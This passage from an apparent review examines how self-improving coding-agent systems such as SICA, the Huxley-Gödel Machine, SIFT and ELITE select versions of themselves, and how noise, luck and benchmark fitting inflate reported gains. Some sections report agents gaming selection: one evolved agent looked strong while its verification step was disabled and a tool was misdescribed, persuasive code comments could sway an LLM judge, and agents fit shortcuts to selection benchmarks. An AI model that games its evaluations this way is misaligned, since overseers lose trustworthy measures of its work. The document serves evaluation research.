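Suppose 16 versions each have a true success rate of 50 per cent and attempt 50 tasks once. Their scores will scatter around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of about 7 points. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected highest of 16 such scores as 1.77 standard deviations above the average. The top version would therefore score about 62 per cent, and the run would appear to show a 12-point gain although nothing had improved. With only four versions, the top score would be about 57 per cent, so the false gain grows as the search tests more versions.

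SICA's 53 per cent is the highest of 16 scores and is probably too high for the same reason. The seven versions from 9 to 15 average 45 per cent on SWE-bench, or 47.5 without version 13. The final agent's true rate is likely in the high forties, which would still be an improvement of about 30 points.

In SICA, a lucky score can also affect the rest of the search, because the version that gets it remains the parent until another version beats that score. A later version that is actually better may fail to do so. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, although their experiments do not isolate it as a cause.

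To measure the exaggeration, Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' requests and solving school mathematics problems, then checked the results on 600 held-out items. With a selection set of 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When the loop started from instructions that were already good, the average reported gains in the 16-item runs were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two of the tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

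These models were rewriting short instructions, not code, so the exact figures do not carry over to SICA. Hu and Tang expect the effect to be larger, other things being equal, when an agent's attempts at the same task vary between runs.

### Identical runs with different results

The standard error reflects chance in both the choice of tasks and the outcome of each attempt. SICA's versions all faced the same 50 tasks, so an easy or hard selection affected them all in much the same way. The variation between repeated attempts is therefore more relevant when comparing versions, and researchers can measure it by rerunning an unchanged agent.

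In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's score varies between identical runs. They tested three models with two scaffolds, at two settings each, and ran every combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 task runs in total. The standard deviation between identical runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Someone who ran an agent once before a change and once after it could easily report a 2-point improvement that did not exist.

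Setting the model's temperature to zero did not help. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. In practice, rounding errors and the way a server groups requests still cause small differences. In one Django task, two runs of the same agent were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory and solved the task.

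On 50 tasks instead of 500, the same variation would be about three times as large, or roughly 5 points at the median of these measurements. The difference between two versions would then have a standard deviation of about 7 points. SICA's fall from 47 to 27 per cent therefore seems less likely to be luck than it did above, and version 13 was probably worse than version 9, unless something went wrong during its test. The rise from 47 to 53 per cent could still easily be due to chance. These estimates are rough, because SICA's sub-agents and short time limit could make it less consistent than the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

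Newer models' results can also vary a good deal between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for building web applications, repeated its full evaluation three times. The standard deviation was 0.004 for Anthropic's Fable 5, the steadiest model, but about six times as large for Opus 4.8. In *AgentLens* (2026), one agent attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Much of the noise therefore comes from tasks at the edge of an agent's ability, and a self-improving system has to improve on those same tasks.

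### The effect of the test computers

An agent's score also depends on the computers that run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same but varied the limits on memory and other resources across six settings. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

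This is partly because strict limits cause crashes. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8 per cent of attempts under the strictest limit and 0.5 per cent with no limit. More memory also made some tasks easier. In a statistics task, some models ran out of memory while installing a large set of standard packages, before writing any of the solution, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory. On SWE-bench, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

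Anthropic's engineers also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when demand was high, although they did not measure the effect. They recommend scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the test conditions are known to match. According to Epoch AI, infrastructure problems also led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini.

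A self-improving system tests its versions one after another, often over days, so a change in the computers or in the model provider's service can look like a change in skill. SICA is especially vulnerable because a slow response can push an attempt past the five-minute limit. But version 13's average time of 113 seconds was normal, so a general slowdown is unlikely to explain its low score. Retesting the parent alongside each new version would guard against such false changes, but testing could cost up to twice as much.

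### Comparing versions task by task

When two versions attempt the same tasks, a paired comparison matches their results task by task. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, both versions solve 40, both fail 44, only the new version solves 11, and only the old version solves 5. The new version gains 6 points, but the only evidence for that gain is the 16 tasks on which the versions disagree. If the versions were equally good, each of those tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would happen about one time in five, so a careful developer would not accept the change on that evidence.

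A paired comparison needs about 2.8² × *q* / *d*² tasks, where *q* is the share of tasks on which the two versions disagree and *d* is the gain to be detected. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, found that about 12 per cent of tasks changed between pass and fail when the same agent ran twice. At that rate, detecting a 2-point gain would take about 2,350 tasks instead of 9,800. This is close to a minimum, because two different versions will usually disagree more often than two runs of the same one. If the agent's chance of passing ranged evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across the tasks, even identical versions would disagree on a third of them, and the comparison would need about 6,500 tasks.

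Pairing costs nothing extra when the versions have already attempted the same tasks. SICA's had, but Robeyns and colleagues published only the totals.

*PACE* (2026) offers a paired test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test keeps a score that starts at 1. On each task where the two versions' results differ, the score rises by half if the new version wins and falls by half if it loses. For an error rate of 5 per cent, the system accepts the new version only if the score reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. The error rate applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 80 useless changes could still accept about four of them.

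Stricter tests do not necessarily produce a better final system. Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules in complete runs, and none did better overall than keeping the highest scorer. With a small selection set, a strict test rejects many real improvements along with the false ones. On the question-sorting task, the gain was 7 to 12 points smaller with a standard significance test than with the simple rule.

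### Repeating the test and using fresh tasks

Repeating the test reduces the noise from individual attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about nine full runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Nine runs are 4,500 attempts, which would cost about $26,000 per version at the Darwin Gödel Machine's price. The result would apply only to those 500 tasks, because repetition cannot correct for an unrepresentative selection. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly, four attempts per task halve the variance of the score, but no number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds of it. New tasks are therefore more useful than repeated ones, if a developer can get them.

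Repeated tests show more modest gains from recent systems. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 evolved agents and their starting versions eight times each. The changes in average score ranged from −2.2 to +6.6 points, and single passes had standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.8 points. The largest gain came from Hyperagents on a set of banking tasks, and over eight passes it is too large to be just noise. The same method's 1.8-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2, with a different scaffold, could be just noise. Every evolved agent solved some tasks that its starting version had never solved, but also failed every attempt at others that its starting version had solved at least once.

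A held-out set is the simplest remedy for an inflated top score. Hu and Tang used 64 held-out items to compare the starting instructions with those in use after 19 rounds, which increased the number of evaluations in the search by about a tenth. This removed the inflation on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. *HarnessBank* (2026) also tested its selected agents once on unseen tasks, and all six gains passed a paired significance test. SICA could have used the other 450 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Testing two versions on them would have taken 900 attempts and cost roughly $2,000 to $5,000. A developer can use a held-out set only once, because choosing another version after seeing the result makes the set part of the selection process.

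### Repeating the whole search

A second search might not produce an equally good agent, even if the first agent's score is accurate. Robeyns and colleagues warn that SICA's early ideas strongly influenced its later ones. If the first version concentrated on an unhelpful feature, such as storing open files for reuse, later versions tended to produce variations on it. The team published only one run of the main experiment, and each additional run would have cost about $7,000.

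Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, repeated complete runs of two other systems three times. The agents in these systems browse the web and improve by writing notes for later tasks, without changing any code. Adding self-improvement increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, and in one small group of tasks the best and worst runs differed by 10 points. An accident early in a run affects the notes, which affect everything the agent does afterwards. Early accidents could also carry forward through code changes, although the experiment did not test that.

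Letting the old agent try each task more than once costs less than a new search. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the same number of attempts. Across three models, the original scaffold averaged 68.2 per cent and an evolved scaffold averaged 67.4 per cent. When the model picked the best of five attempts with the original, the average was 72.3 per cent. With only 89 tasks and two runs, these differences are uncertain, but they are no evidence that the search was worth its cost. On the long games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, however, revising the scaffold separately for each task beat repeated attempts by 80 per cent.

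None of these remedies corrects a faulty task, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

### Small gains on reasoning tasks

Robeyns and colleagues also ran SICA on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. SICA added a symbolic calculator, a geometry specialist and several ways of checking answers, but the scores barely improved.

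The starting agent averaged 76 per cent across the two tests. Its reasoning model, o3-mini, scores 87 per cent on AIME and 79 per cent on GPQA by itself when set to high reasoning effort, an average of 83. The scaffold therefore seems to have lowered the model's score, although the effort settings may have differed. According to the logs, the main agent often just passed the question to o3-mini and used little else in the scaffold. Robeyns and colleagues also suspect that steps added to encourage reasoning interrupted a model that had already learned to reason in its own way.

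There was also little room for a measurable gain. Detecting a rise from 76 to 83 per cent would take about 520 questions for each version without pairing their results question by question, but the two tests together contain fewer than half that many.

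## The Huxley-Gödel Machine and SIFT, two ways of testing fewer candidates

Testing every candidate thoroughly soon exhausts a developer's budget, but brief tests give very noisy scores. Two later systems try to use a limited number of task runs where they will help most. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) decides after every task run which version to test or modify next. SIFT has a language model compare the code of different versions before any of them is fully tested.

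### A high score and good descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA choose parents mainly by benchmark score, on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. A high-scoring agent's descendants may never improve on it, and the best agent in the archive can descend from a mediocre one.

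For example, suppose one change makes an agent attempt every task three times and submit the best answer. Its score rises, but it is no better at editing its own code. Another change splits a tangled file of control logic into small, clearly named parts, which leaves the score unchanged but makes later edits less likely to break anything. A system that selects agents only by score would build on the first agent and neglect the second.

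### Ranking agents by their descendants

HGM takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade-metaproductivity as the score to expect from the best agent in its clade when the search ends. Nobody can know that value halfway through a search, so HGM estimates it from the results so far:

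pooled score = tasks passed by the agent and all its descendants / tasks attempted by the agent and all its descendants

In this invented archive, agents A and B are both children of the starting agent, and each has two children of its own:

| Agent | Parent | Own results | Own score | Results with descendants | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | starting agent | 6 of 10 | 60% | 13 of 30 | 43% |
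| A1 | A | 4 of 10 | 40% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| A2 | A | 3 of 10 | 30% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| B | starting agent | 4 of 10 | 40% | 26 of 50 | 52% |
| B1 | B | 11 of 20 | 55% | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| B2 | B | 11 of 20 | 55% | 11 of 20 | 55% |

A has the highest individual score in the archive, so SICA would use it as the next parent. But both of A's children did worse than A, while both of B's did better than B. The pooled score puts B ahead of A, and it rests on more evidence than A's own 60 per cent, which comes from only 10 task runs. A new agent has no children, so HGM at first judges it by its own score, as the older systems do.

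The definition concerns the best descendant, whereas the pooled score is an average. HGM narrows this difference by testing strong agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with exact knowledge of clade-metaproductivity could act as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine under some simplifying assumptions, including that only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, and proofs use no resources. Their proof does not show how close the pooled score comes to the exact value.

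### Creating and testing as separate steps

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine test each new agent as soon as they create it. A new agent that fails its first nine tasks is still tested on the rest of its quota, even if an older agent looks more promising. HGM separates creating from testing, so at each step it either creates one new agent or runs one existing agent on one task.

HGM creates a new agent whenever the number of task runs so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents in the archive. Otherwise, it tests an existing agent on another task. This rule allows about 16 agents after 100 task runs and about 55 after 800. At 800 runs, the average agent has attempted only 14 or 15 tasks, compared with 60 for most working candidates in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

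HGM chooses agents by Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for dividing trials between options of uncertain value. It draws a random number for each agent from a range of plausible success rates and picks the agent with the highest number. The range is wide for an agent with few results and narrow for one with many. HGM bases the ranges on pooled results when choosing a parent, and on each agent's own results when choosing an agent to test.

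In the invented archive, a draw for A would beat a draw for B about 23 per cent of the time early in the search, so a weaker-looking line still gets some chances. HGM narrows the ranges as the budget runs down, and with a tenth of the budget left, A would beat B only about 1 per cent of the time.

At the end, HGM picks the agent with the highest cautious estimate, not the highest score. The cautious estimate is the success rate that the agent very probably exceeds. At 99 per cent confidence, it is about 53 per cent for an agent that passed 9 of 10 tasks, but 60 per cent for one that passed 45 of 60. This offers some protection against top scores inflated by luck. This protection matters in HGM because easy tasks tend to finish sooner than hard ones, which inflates early scores. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass all of their first ten tasks before their scores dropped quickly. The distortion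 had almost disappeared after 50 task runs, but the average agent gets fewer than that.

### How well the pooled score predicts

Wang and colleagues measured the real productivity of every agent in a finished search by the best score among its descendants. They then calculated the correlation between this measure and each system's guide for choosing parents, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. To keep the outcome being predicted out of HGM's guide, they excluded the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant.

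| Guide for choosing parents | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Pooled score (HGM) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures give more influence to predictions based on more task runs. The pooled score does better in every column, although its unweighted lead over SICA's guide on SWE-bench is small. The comparison is not quite even, because each correlation apparently comes from that system's own archive. Both older systems use an agent's own score as their guide, yet their correlations differ.

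The weak correlations of an agent's own score have two possible causes. Coding skill and capacity to improve may be different abilities. But a score from a few dozen tasks is so noisy that it would correlate weakly with any measure, even if the two abilities were the same. The pooled score draws on more task runs, so it is less noisy. Wang and colleagues do not separate the two causes, which would require testing the same agents many more times. In either case, the pooled score is the better guide for a developer choosing parents on a budget.

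### Scores and processor time

Wang and colleagues gave each of the three systems the same starting agent and up to 800 task runs. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the changes and GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, a large Qwen3-Coder model wrote the changes and a small one attempted the tasks.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU hours | Polyglot | CPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
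| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM's lead in accuracy could be due to chance. On SWE-bench it solved 34 tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32. On Polyglot the gap of 3.4 points is smaller than its standard error of about 4.3.

The saving in processor time is much larger, probably mainly because HGM starts a new job on a processor as soon as the previous one ends, while the older systems leave processors idle until the slowest test in a batch finishes. The saving does not come from running fewer tests, since every system had the same limit of 800 task runs. The cost of model calls will not necessarily fall by the same factor. All the experiments, across the three systems, cost about $5,000 in total.

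In a longer search with 8,000 task runs on the whole of SWE-bench Verified, HGM raised its agent's score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues then tested this agent on SWE-bench Lite, where 207 of the 300 tasks had not been in the set used for the search. It solved 40.1 per cent of those 207, compared with 34.8 per cent for its starting agent and 39.6 per cent for SWE-agent, a scaffold built by people, with the same model. Wang and colleagues describe the agent's design as human-level. Its lead over SWE-agent is one task, so the two can fairly be called about equal.

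Another group's results on transfer are less encouraging. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran HGM for 200 task runs with a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the Polyglot score rose from 50.8 to 77.9 per cent. But on a subset of SWE-bench Pro, the resulting scaffold scored 13.3 per cent, compared with 16.7 for the starting agent. On a multilingual version of SWE-bench, it scored 1.6 points higher than the starting agent. Both differences may be due to chance, but little of the 27-point gain on Polyglot seems to have carried over to large projects.

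Liu and colleagues' own system keeps HGM's method of choosing parents but changes what the modifying agent sees. That agent often gets two attempts to compare instead of one failed attempt, either by one agent on different tasks or by different agents on the same task. With the same number of task runs, this system reached 93.2 per cent on Polyglot and 26.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. Liu and colleagues report few independent runs, but the size of the Polyglot gap suggests that a good diagnosis may matter as much as a good choice of parent.

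### SIFT and the model as judge

HGM still evaluates an agent only by running it. SIFT, which researchers at MIT and Sakana AI presented in September 2026, adds an assessment that takes much less compute. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), a language model judges two versions of the agent by reading their code. It receives the source files that differ between the versions, but no benchmark tasks or results, and is told to rank the versions by how likely they are to improve the agent's performance. It must write out its reasoning before ranking them, so that the reasoning can affect the choice.

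Each new candidate faces up to ten of the strongest versions in the archive. SIFT combines the wins and losses with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every version *i* a strength θi:

P(*i* beats *j*) = θi / (θi + θj)

If one version has a strength of 3 and another a strength of 1, the first should win 75 per cent of their comparisons. SIFT finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded results. It can therefore rank two versions it has never compared directly, as long as it has compared both with some of the same other versions. It also adds a small number of imaginary wins to each side of every pair, because otherwise a candidate that had won all its comparisons would get an infinite strength.

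The strengths matter only through the order they produce. SIFT draws parents at random with this weight, where rank 0 is the best:

weight = e^(−judge rank − accuracy rank) / (1 + times already chosen as a parent)

A version that is first in both rankings and has not yet been a parent has a weight of 1, while one that the judge ranks first but that comes fourth in accuracy has a weight of 0.05. For a candidate that hasn't been tested yet, SIFT uses the parent's accuracy, so it can build on the candidate before the test is finished.

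### The cost of ten opinions

Fu and colleagues measured the cost of each step on Polyglot with GPT-5 mini writing the changes, GPT-5.4 as the judge and o3-mini attempting the tasks:

| Step for one candidate | Cost | CPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the change | $0.12 | 0.186 hours |
| Ten comparisons at $0.044 | $0.44 | 0.042 hours |
| Test on 50 tasks | $6.00 | 2.6 hours |

Ten comparisons cost about one-fourteenth as much as the test and take about two and a half minutes of processor time instead of more than two and a half hours. Judging 30 candidates costs $13.20, which saves money if it makes at least three full tests unnecessary. Writing and judging 30 candidates but testing only the best ten would cost about $77, compared with about $184 for testing all 30 without a judge.

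SIFT as published does not apply such a cut-off, which Fu and colleagues leave to future work. Every candidate that passes a quick check on four tasks joins a queue for the full test, and the judge's ranking influences its place. Some candidates may still be in the queue when the run ends. SIFT also relies on full tests to confirm any gain, unlike ELITE, which selects versions without running any tasks.

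### Results and fair comparisons

| System | 225 Polyglot tasks attempted by Qwen3-30B | 225 Polyglot tasks attempted by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| HGM | 30.5% | – |
| SIFT without a judge | – | 29.8% |
| SIFT with Qwen3-480B as judge | 31.1% | – |
| SIFT with GPT-5 mini as judge | – | 31.6% |
| SIFT with GPT-5.4 as judge | 32.0% | 35.1% |

The run that reached 31.1 per cent with Qwen3-30B cost $34 and took 224 CPU hours. For the run that reached 35.1 per cent with o3-mini, Fu and colleagues report about $150 and 42 CPU hours in one place, and $87 and 59 CPU hours in another. Three repeats of the o3-mini experiment scored between 32.0 and 35.6 per cent.

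The comparison with HGM on Qwen3-30B is nearly like for like, because both methods used the same models to write changes and attempt tasks. SIFT's lead of 0.6 points is about one exercise, so its advantage there is that it used 224 CPU hours instead of 347. SIFT's final score is also more independent of its search, because SIFT searched on only 50 exercises, while HGM drew its tests from the whole benchmark.

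The o3-mini results are harder to compare. SIFT and the Darwin Gödel Machine started with the same agent, which scored 14.2 per cent, and used the same model for the tasks. But the Darwin Gödel Machine used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write its changes, and Anthropic had since withdrawn that model, so Fu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini instead. They consider the two models comparable, with Polyglot scores of 34.7 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 32.0 for Claude. SIFT's best result also depended on a much newer model, GPT-5.4, as the judge. All four runs of the full system beat the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7 per cent, so SIFT's lead is probably real, but some of it may come from the newer models.

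SIFT's $34 or $150 isn't directly comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000, which covered SWE-bench tasks and a more expensive model. On Polyglot with o3-mini, testing 80 Darwin Gödel Machine candidates would cost about $400, or $5 each. SIFT's $87 for 20 candidates comes to a little over $4 each. Most of the saving therefore comes from testing 20 or 30 candidates instead of 80.

Removing the judge lowered the o3-mini score from 35.1 to 29.8 per cent, though Fu and colleagues give only one result for the search without it. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, they also retested the top two agents from a search with a judge and the top two from a search without one. Excluding scores from the search itself, the agents from the judged search averaged 51.4 per cent over three tests each, and the others 46.7. The better agent from the judged search scored 53.3 per cent and the better one from the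 other search 51.1, a difference of about one task. Running tests and changes in parallel sped up the search more than the judge did.

### What a judge can see and what only running reveals

The judge's opinions do carry information. Across 50 versions from a Polyglot search, the rank correlation between the judge's strengths and the measured accuracy was 0.68. It fell to 0.40 when the judge saw only the list of changes that led to each version instead of the complete files. Reconstructing a program from a chain of edits can make it hard to keep track of what the final version does.

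Reading can also expose faults that a score does not show. In a search on Terminal-Bench, the agent with the highest score during the search had a new step for verifying its own work, but the step was switched off by default. The judge noted that it "likely does nothing on default runs". The agent's rewritten command tool also opened a fresh shell on every call, although it was described as remembering earlier commands. This agent passed 19 of 50 tasks during the search but averaged only 28.1 per cent over three runs of the full benchmark, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2. The agent the judge ranked highest had passed 18 of 50 and averaged 36.7 per cent. Repeated testing could also have exposed the weaker agent, but three runs of 89 tasks are far more expensive than ten comparisons.

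The judge cannot tell from the code how a language model will behave when it uses that code, for instance whether it will ever call a new tool. SIFT also cuts off each file at 30,000 characters and tells the judge to assume that imports from files it cannot see will work, so the judge can miss a broken import that a short test would catch at once.

The judge is also less reliable at separating good candidates from slightly better ones. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 ranked 20 agents almost as well overall as GPT-5.4 did, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.72. But among its own top five, GPT-5 agreed with the measured order in only half of the pairs, no better than chance. GPT-5.4 got every pair in its top five right, though this is a small sample from one search. Fu and colleagues suggest using a cheaper judge for most comparisons and a stronger one for the leading candidates.

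### A judge with a consistent bias

Random mistakes by the judge tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent preference does not. If a judge picks the shorter of two equally good versions 80 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model will give the shorter version four times the strength of the other, because 4 / (4 + 1) is 80 per cent. Further comparisons only make that estimate more precise. The model cannot distinguish a preference for short code from a difference in quality.

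Such a bias affects both which agents become parents and which ones get tested early. Dropping three places in the judge's ranking makes an agent about one-twentieth as likely to become a parent. A good test result can offset the drop, but the low ranking also delays the test. Over many rounds, the archive could shift toward the kinds of agents the judge ranks highly. The judge also reads the comments in the code, so a change with persuasive comments might win comparisons it doesn't deserve.

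Fu and colleagues observed a bias in the judge, which tended to favour cautious changes over ones that added machinery. On SWE-bench it ranked a version that accepted more patch formats above one that tried to rescue malformed patches, because a rescue might put an edit in the wrong place without warning. The version it ranked lower scored slightly higher on repeated tests, 53.8 to 50.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The preference may often be sound. In one Polyglot lineage, a single line of instructions and a tool for running tests did as well as a later version with a large extra tool. But some useful changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine, such as making several attempts and choosing between them, also added machinery.

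At the end of its search, SIFT returns the version with the highest measured accuracy, not the one the judge ranked highest. A biased judge is therefore unlikely to get a clearly bad agent accepted, but it can keep good ones from being explored without anyone noticing. One safeguard would be to run full tests on a few randomly chosen candidates with low rankings. At $6 each on Polyglot, these tests would cost little and would show whether the judge was regularly wrong about a certain type of change.

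### The Red Queen Gödel Machine and an evaluator that evolves

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) extends HGM so that the evaluator improves along with the agent. Iacob argues in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that a fixed test becomes "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". In the new system, one evaluator stays fixed for a period and grades every agent, while the search produces rival evaluators and scores them on examples with known answers, such as code patches that human reviewers accepted or rejected. If a rival does better, it takes over at the end of the period. The system then erases every result that depended on the old evaluator, because grades from different evaluators are not comparable. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best agent solved 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0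 per cent for a search with a fixed evaluator. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra and kept the benchmark's ordinary tests, but each was run only once.

In experiments with scientific papers, such a system corrected a known bias. A reviewer evolved by the fixed-evaluator search accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the machine-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the human decisions 80 per cent of the time, though this reviewer was less accurate overall than the lenient one. The researchers also had to know which bias they wanted to remove, so SIFT's users would have to discover their judge's bias before correcting it this way.

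## ELITE, a system that improves without scoring its candidates

SIFT and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reduce testing, but both still use benchmark results to choose which versions to build on. ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate) uses no benchmark results. A language model reads several modified versions of the agent and combines their useful parts into the next one. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compares ELITE with two score-based systems. ELITE scored close to both on the benchmark those systems had used for selection, and did better than both on two others.

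Besides cost, another reason to avoid scores is that many kinds of work have no benchmark, and building one can be expensive. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, point out that a reliable numerical score requires expert knowledge and labelled examples. Their system compares versions in pairs instead of scoring them.

### Seven changes from one parent

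At the start of each generation, a model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements, each aimed at one weakness in the code. The current agent then implements each proposal in a separate copy of itself, so none of the seven versions contains another's changes.

After a first round of validity checks, the agent reads a summary of the surviving versions and shortlists one to three. It studies their complete code changes, looking for parts that work together, overlap, conflict, remain unfinished or add needless complexity. It then rewrites the chosen parts as one consistent change to the unmodified parent. If the result passes a second, stricter set of checks, it becomes the new parent. Otherwise the old parent stays. A full run has ten generations.

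In one generation, two of the seven versions changed the tool that runs commands. The first made the tool report each command's exit status, a number that shows whether the command succeeded. The second let the tool read very long output without stalling. Ren and colleagues tested both versions on a command that prints 100,000 lines and then fails with status 7. The first version timed out, and the second returned every line but no status. A tool that combined the two changes returned every line and the status.

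Rewriting the parts also lets the agent repair them. In one version, the editing tool accepted an approximate match when it could not find the text to replace. When told to replace "timeout_s", which was not in the file, it replaced "timeout_ms". The combined version ignores differences in trailing spaces but otherwise requires an exact match.

### What the validity checks catch

The first set of checks confirms that a version contains a change, that its Python files compile, and that its modules and tools load. It also confirms that only permitted files were altered and that any new software the version needs can be installed. The second set adds short trial runs to check that every tool call receives a result, that messages arrive in the right order, and that the agent stops within a set limit. Ordinary scripts run all these checks without a language model.

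In one run with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the first set of checks rejected seven of 48 versions. Six of these rejections were false alarms from an overcautious check on data types, and the seventh was for changing a file outside the permitted area. The second set of checks rejected two of seven combined versions, one for using tools in the wrong order and one for exceeding the limit on calls.

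The checks are simple but make a large difference. Ren and colleagues ran ELITE three times without them, and the average score across three benchmarks fell from the starting agent's 62.7 per cent to 52.0. With the checks, it rose to 76.1. A score-based system would probably have detected such a decline, but ELITE has only these checks to stop a broken version from becoming the parent of the next.

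### Results on three benchmarks

For the main comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and ELITE began with the same agent and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash both to write changes and to attempt tasks. The two older systems selected versions by their results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, many of whose tasks OpenAI considers broken. ELITE received no results. Ren and colleagues then tested the finished agents on the same 60 tasks, and on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 Polyglot exercises that no system had used in its search. The scores are averages of three complete searches per system:

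| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

On Pro, ELITE finished less than two tasks behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On the other two benchmarks, ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 points, while the two older systems stayed within 1.3 points of the starting agent. Poor handling of the Huxley-Gödel Machine probably doesn't explain its weaker results there, since five members of the ELITE team had worked on that system with Wang and colleagues.

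The pattern suggests that the older systems fitted their agents to the selection set. A change that suits those 60 tasks raises the score even if it helps nowhere else, and repeated selection accumulates such changes. Retesting the finished agents removes the effect of lucky attempts during the search, but not the effect of fitting. ELITE never received any results, so it could not fit its agents to them in this way.

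An agent can be fitted to particular tasks or to the benchmark as a whole. *Bad Genius* (2026) describes shortcuts that work throughout a benchmark, so testing on new tasks from it does not expose them. Pro, for example, often gives the agent detailed requirements and a description of the expected interfaces, whereas Verified gives only the fault report. A scaffold built around the extra information could do well on new Pro tasks and gain nothing on Verified. Running the finished agents on other Pro tasks would help distinguish the two kinds of fitting, but Ren and colleagues did not report such a test.

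### How far 50 tasks and three searches go

Every ELITE search beat every search by the older systems on both of the other benchmarks. On Verified, the three ELITE agents scored 72 to 74 per cent, and the six agents from the older systems scored 62 to 68. On Polyglot, the ELITE agents scored 68 to 72 per cent and the others 62 to 66. If all the systems were equally good, ELITE would take the top three of nine places on a given benchmark about one time in 84, so its lead on these tasks is probably real.

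It is less certain that the lead would hold on other tasks. A gain of 9.3 points is fewer than five tasks out of 50, and 5.3 points is fewer than three. If the 50 Verified tasks were a random sample, the unpaired standard error of the difference between ELITE and the starting agent would be about 9 points, roughly the size of the gain. Running more searches cannot reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and all 50 come from Django and Sphinx. *HarnessCompass* (2026) has a stronger design because it searches on 50 Verified tasks and measures performance on the other 450.

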